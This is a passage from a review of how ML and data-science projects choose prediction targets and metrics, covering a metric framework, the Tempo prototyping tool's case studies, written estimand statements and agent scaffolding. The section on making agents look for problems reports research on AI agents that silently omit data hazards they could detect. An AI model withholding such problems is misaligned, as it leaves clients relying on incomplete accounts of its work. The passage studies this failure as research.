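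For a task that assigns one label to a whole image, the tree generally leads to expected cost if some mistakes are worse than others. Otherwise it leads to accuracy, balanced accuracy or a correlation measure, depending mainly on how common the classes are. It adds a metric that covers many thresholds, such as AUC, and a calibration metric if the user asks for one. Two projects that use identical networks can get different metrics. For example, radiotherapy planning needs exact contours, while cell tracking may depend more on where the cells' centres are.

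A consortium of 73 experts developed the framework through five workshops and nine surveys. More than 75% of them had to approve each part of the final recommendations, and at most 7% disagreed with any part. The researchers also applied the framework to example problems, including ones using microscope images of sperm and CT scans of livers. This is good evidence that experts accept the advice and that it produces an answer, but not that people who use it choose better metrics than people who don't.

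Maier-Hein and colleagues say that no method exists for showing quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another. A partial test still seems possible. Clinicians could rank several models by how useful their outputs are, and researchers could check whether metrics chosen with the framework match that ranking more closely than metrics chosen without it.

The framework usually recommends several metrics, because a single metric rarely covers everything that matters. If the metrics rank different models highest, the client still has to choose between the models, and comparing their error profiles might help.

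### Prototypes that experts can criticise

Tools for choosing the target are much rarer. Guerdan and colleagues know of only two systems designed specifically for this, Tempo and one by Gala and colleagues.

*Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to let experts see a model before the team commits to it. A data scientist writes short queries that define what the model predicts, for whom, when and from which inputs. The system trains a prototype, then shows its performance and lists subgroups for which the outcome or the errors are unusual. It also raises an alert if a model with only five inputs performs at least 95% as well as the full one, which may mean that the target is trivial to predict or that experts would learn nothing new from the model.

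The researchers tried Tempo with three teams. One team, at a start-up, wanted to predict whether people would return to a browser tab. The researchers suspected that the version looking at least five minutes ahead was picking up short-term habits, which the start-up's product manager found less useful. The manager suggested predicting a return after more than an hour but before some cut-off, to show which tabs were worth keeping open. The researchers then tried a window of one to five hours.

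The first model in a hospital system predicted whether patients with sepsis would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in the next eight hours. Subgroup results showed that it mostly identified patients who had already received the drugs. An analyst concluded that it gave clinicians no new information and rebuilt it without those patients. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness.

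The third team wanted to predict which home-care patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The prototype had an AUC of 0.585, and an alert showed that a history of heart failure, kidney disease and cancer alone predicted returns almost as well. A pharmacy expert called such a model completely unsurprising and suggested looking for preventable causes within each disease. The team tried modeling only kidney patients, but there were just 1,849 of them and the AUC fell to 0.51.

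A clinical pharmacist then asked what staff would do with the prediction, such as give the patient extra education or argue that home care was the wrong choice. The team drafted a new specification comparing patients sent home with patients sent to nursing facilities. That is closer to a decision somebody has to make, though the two groups probably differ in ways that would make the comparison misleading. The project didn't produce a viable specification.

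Finding this out early is still useful, and the CarCorp team might have stopped sooner with such a tool. But Sivaraman and colleagues had no comparison group, did most of the initial data cleaning and modelling themselves, and say that a more controlled evaluation is needed. The case studies also don't show whether the revised targets led to better decisions. Fast prototypes might even make one problem worse, because a team that can test ten targets in an afternoon can more easily drift towards the one with the highest AUC.

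### Stating the quantity before the analysis

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart argued in 2021 that social scientists should state the quantity they want to estimate before choosing a statistical model. They should define the quantity for each person and specify which people it covers. For the telephone company, the statement might read: "For every customer with an open account on 1 March, the chance of closing it within 90 days without a call, minus the chance with a call."

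That sentence rules out a list of likely leavers and a list of valuable customers. It also shows that closing dates alone aren't enough to answer the question, and the manager can read it in a few seconds. But she might approve it without thinking, and it doesn't specify a metric.

The experiments on AI agents give some indirect evidence about written specifications. Zhang and Coston's newer models and Nesta's agents nearly always succeeded once the prompt included the missing context, but in both cases the person writing the prompt already knew about the problem. Stating the quantity in writing isn't always enough either, since Bertran and colleagues' agents were given it and still constructed the variables differently.

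Software could help a client who doesn't know what to write. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) proposes systems that ask in ordinary language about the world the user knows and turn the answers into a provisional statistical description. The systems would keep unresolved alternatives open instead of quietly picking one. The paper cites rTisane, which helps analysts make their implicit assumptions explicit, as an existing step in this direction. It also notes that sometimes nobody available knows the answer.

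### Making an agent look for problems

If an agent can recognise a problem but doesn't mention it, changing its instructions may be enough to make it do so. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested this on data preparation, where a hazard might be a file that mixes units or leaves out companies that have since failed. Their benchmark has 33 versions of ten tasks. Some versions name a hazard in the prompt, and others leave the agent to find it. The prepared data and the agent's warnings about hazards are scored separately.

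One test compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a four-step routine. The agent first plans by writing down the goals, likely input files and expected outputs, then does the work. The third step checks the answer, and the fourth either sends the agent back with corrections or calls in a human.

| Measure | Without the routine | With the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported, overall | 74% | 90% |
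| Hazards reported when the prompt didn't name them | 57% | 74% |
| Hazards reported when the prompt named them | 76% | 93% |
| Average task score | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure is substantially "an elicitation problem rather than only a capability problem". That seems fair for this model, since the routine contained no hints about particular tasks. Even with the routine, the model missed about a quarter of the hazards that the prompt didn't name. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from it.

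The rise in the task score overstates the value of looking for problems. Nearly half of the rise came from accepting answers that the agent gave in the wrong format. Most of the rest came from planning, while checking and retrying contributed only 6%. An agent therefore seems to benefit more from planning than from reviewing its own answer.

Unlike a missing metric, these hazards leave traces in the data, and agents found some kinds much more easily than others. Without the routine, Haiku missed one of 19 unit problems but all 18 cases in which the documentation described the wrong file format. The Ambig-DS agents almost never noticed a missing metric, so it could well be one of the harder kinds to find. The hazard rates also don't count needless warnings, and a client who receives 20 caveats may overlook the one about the target.

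A more direct test would require the agent, before it trains anything, to name its target, its metric and at least one alternative it rejected. The Ambig-DS tasks would suit this test. Researchers could measure how often the agent's answer includes the intended target and metric, and how often it claims that a fully specified task is ambiguous.

### Choosing among the methods

A method that depends on someone noticing an ambiguity helps little against silent misframing. The table compares the methods by whether they depend on this, what they cover, and the resources they require.

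| Method | If nobody has noticed the ambiguity | Target or metric | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing error profiles | Helps only if the modeller makes it routine | Metric | About 20 comparisons in the one test with people described here |
| Metric questionnaire | Helps with anything on its list | Metric and type of problem | Answers that need knowledge of the field |
| Prototypes for experts | Can help if an expert finds the results odd or useless | Mainly target, timing and population | Meetings, plus work to prepare the data |
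| Written statement of the quantity | Can help, because the writer has to choose | Target | Reading and correcting a short statement |
| Planning routine for agents | Helped one model find data hazards | Tested on neither | Reading the warnings, and 36% more tokens per task |

The written statement is the way to raise the question of the target that takes the least effort, so it makes sense to require one on every project. A prototype takes far more work. The pharmacy experts' feedback meetings lasted only about half an hour each, but the collaboration around them took three months. That much work could be worthwhile for a hospital alert but excessive for a single mailing.

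The target should be settled before the metric, because error profiles describe mistakes about a particular target and have to be redrawn if it changes. Changing the target late can also mean collecting new data and training another model, while changing the metric late may require only a new threshold.
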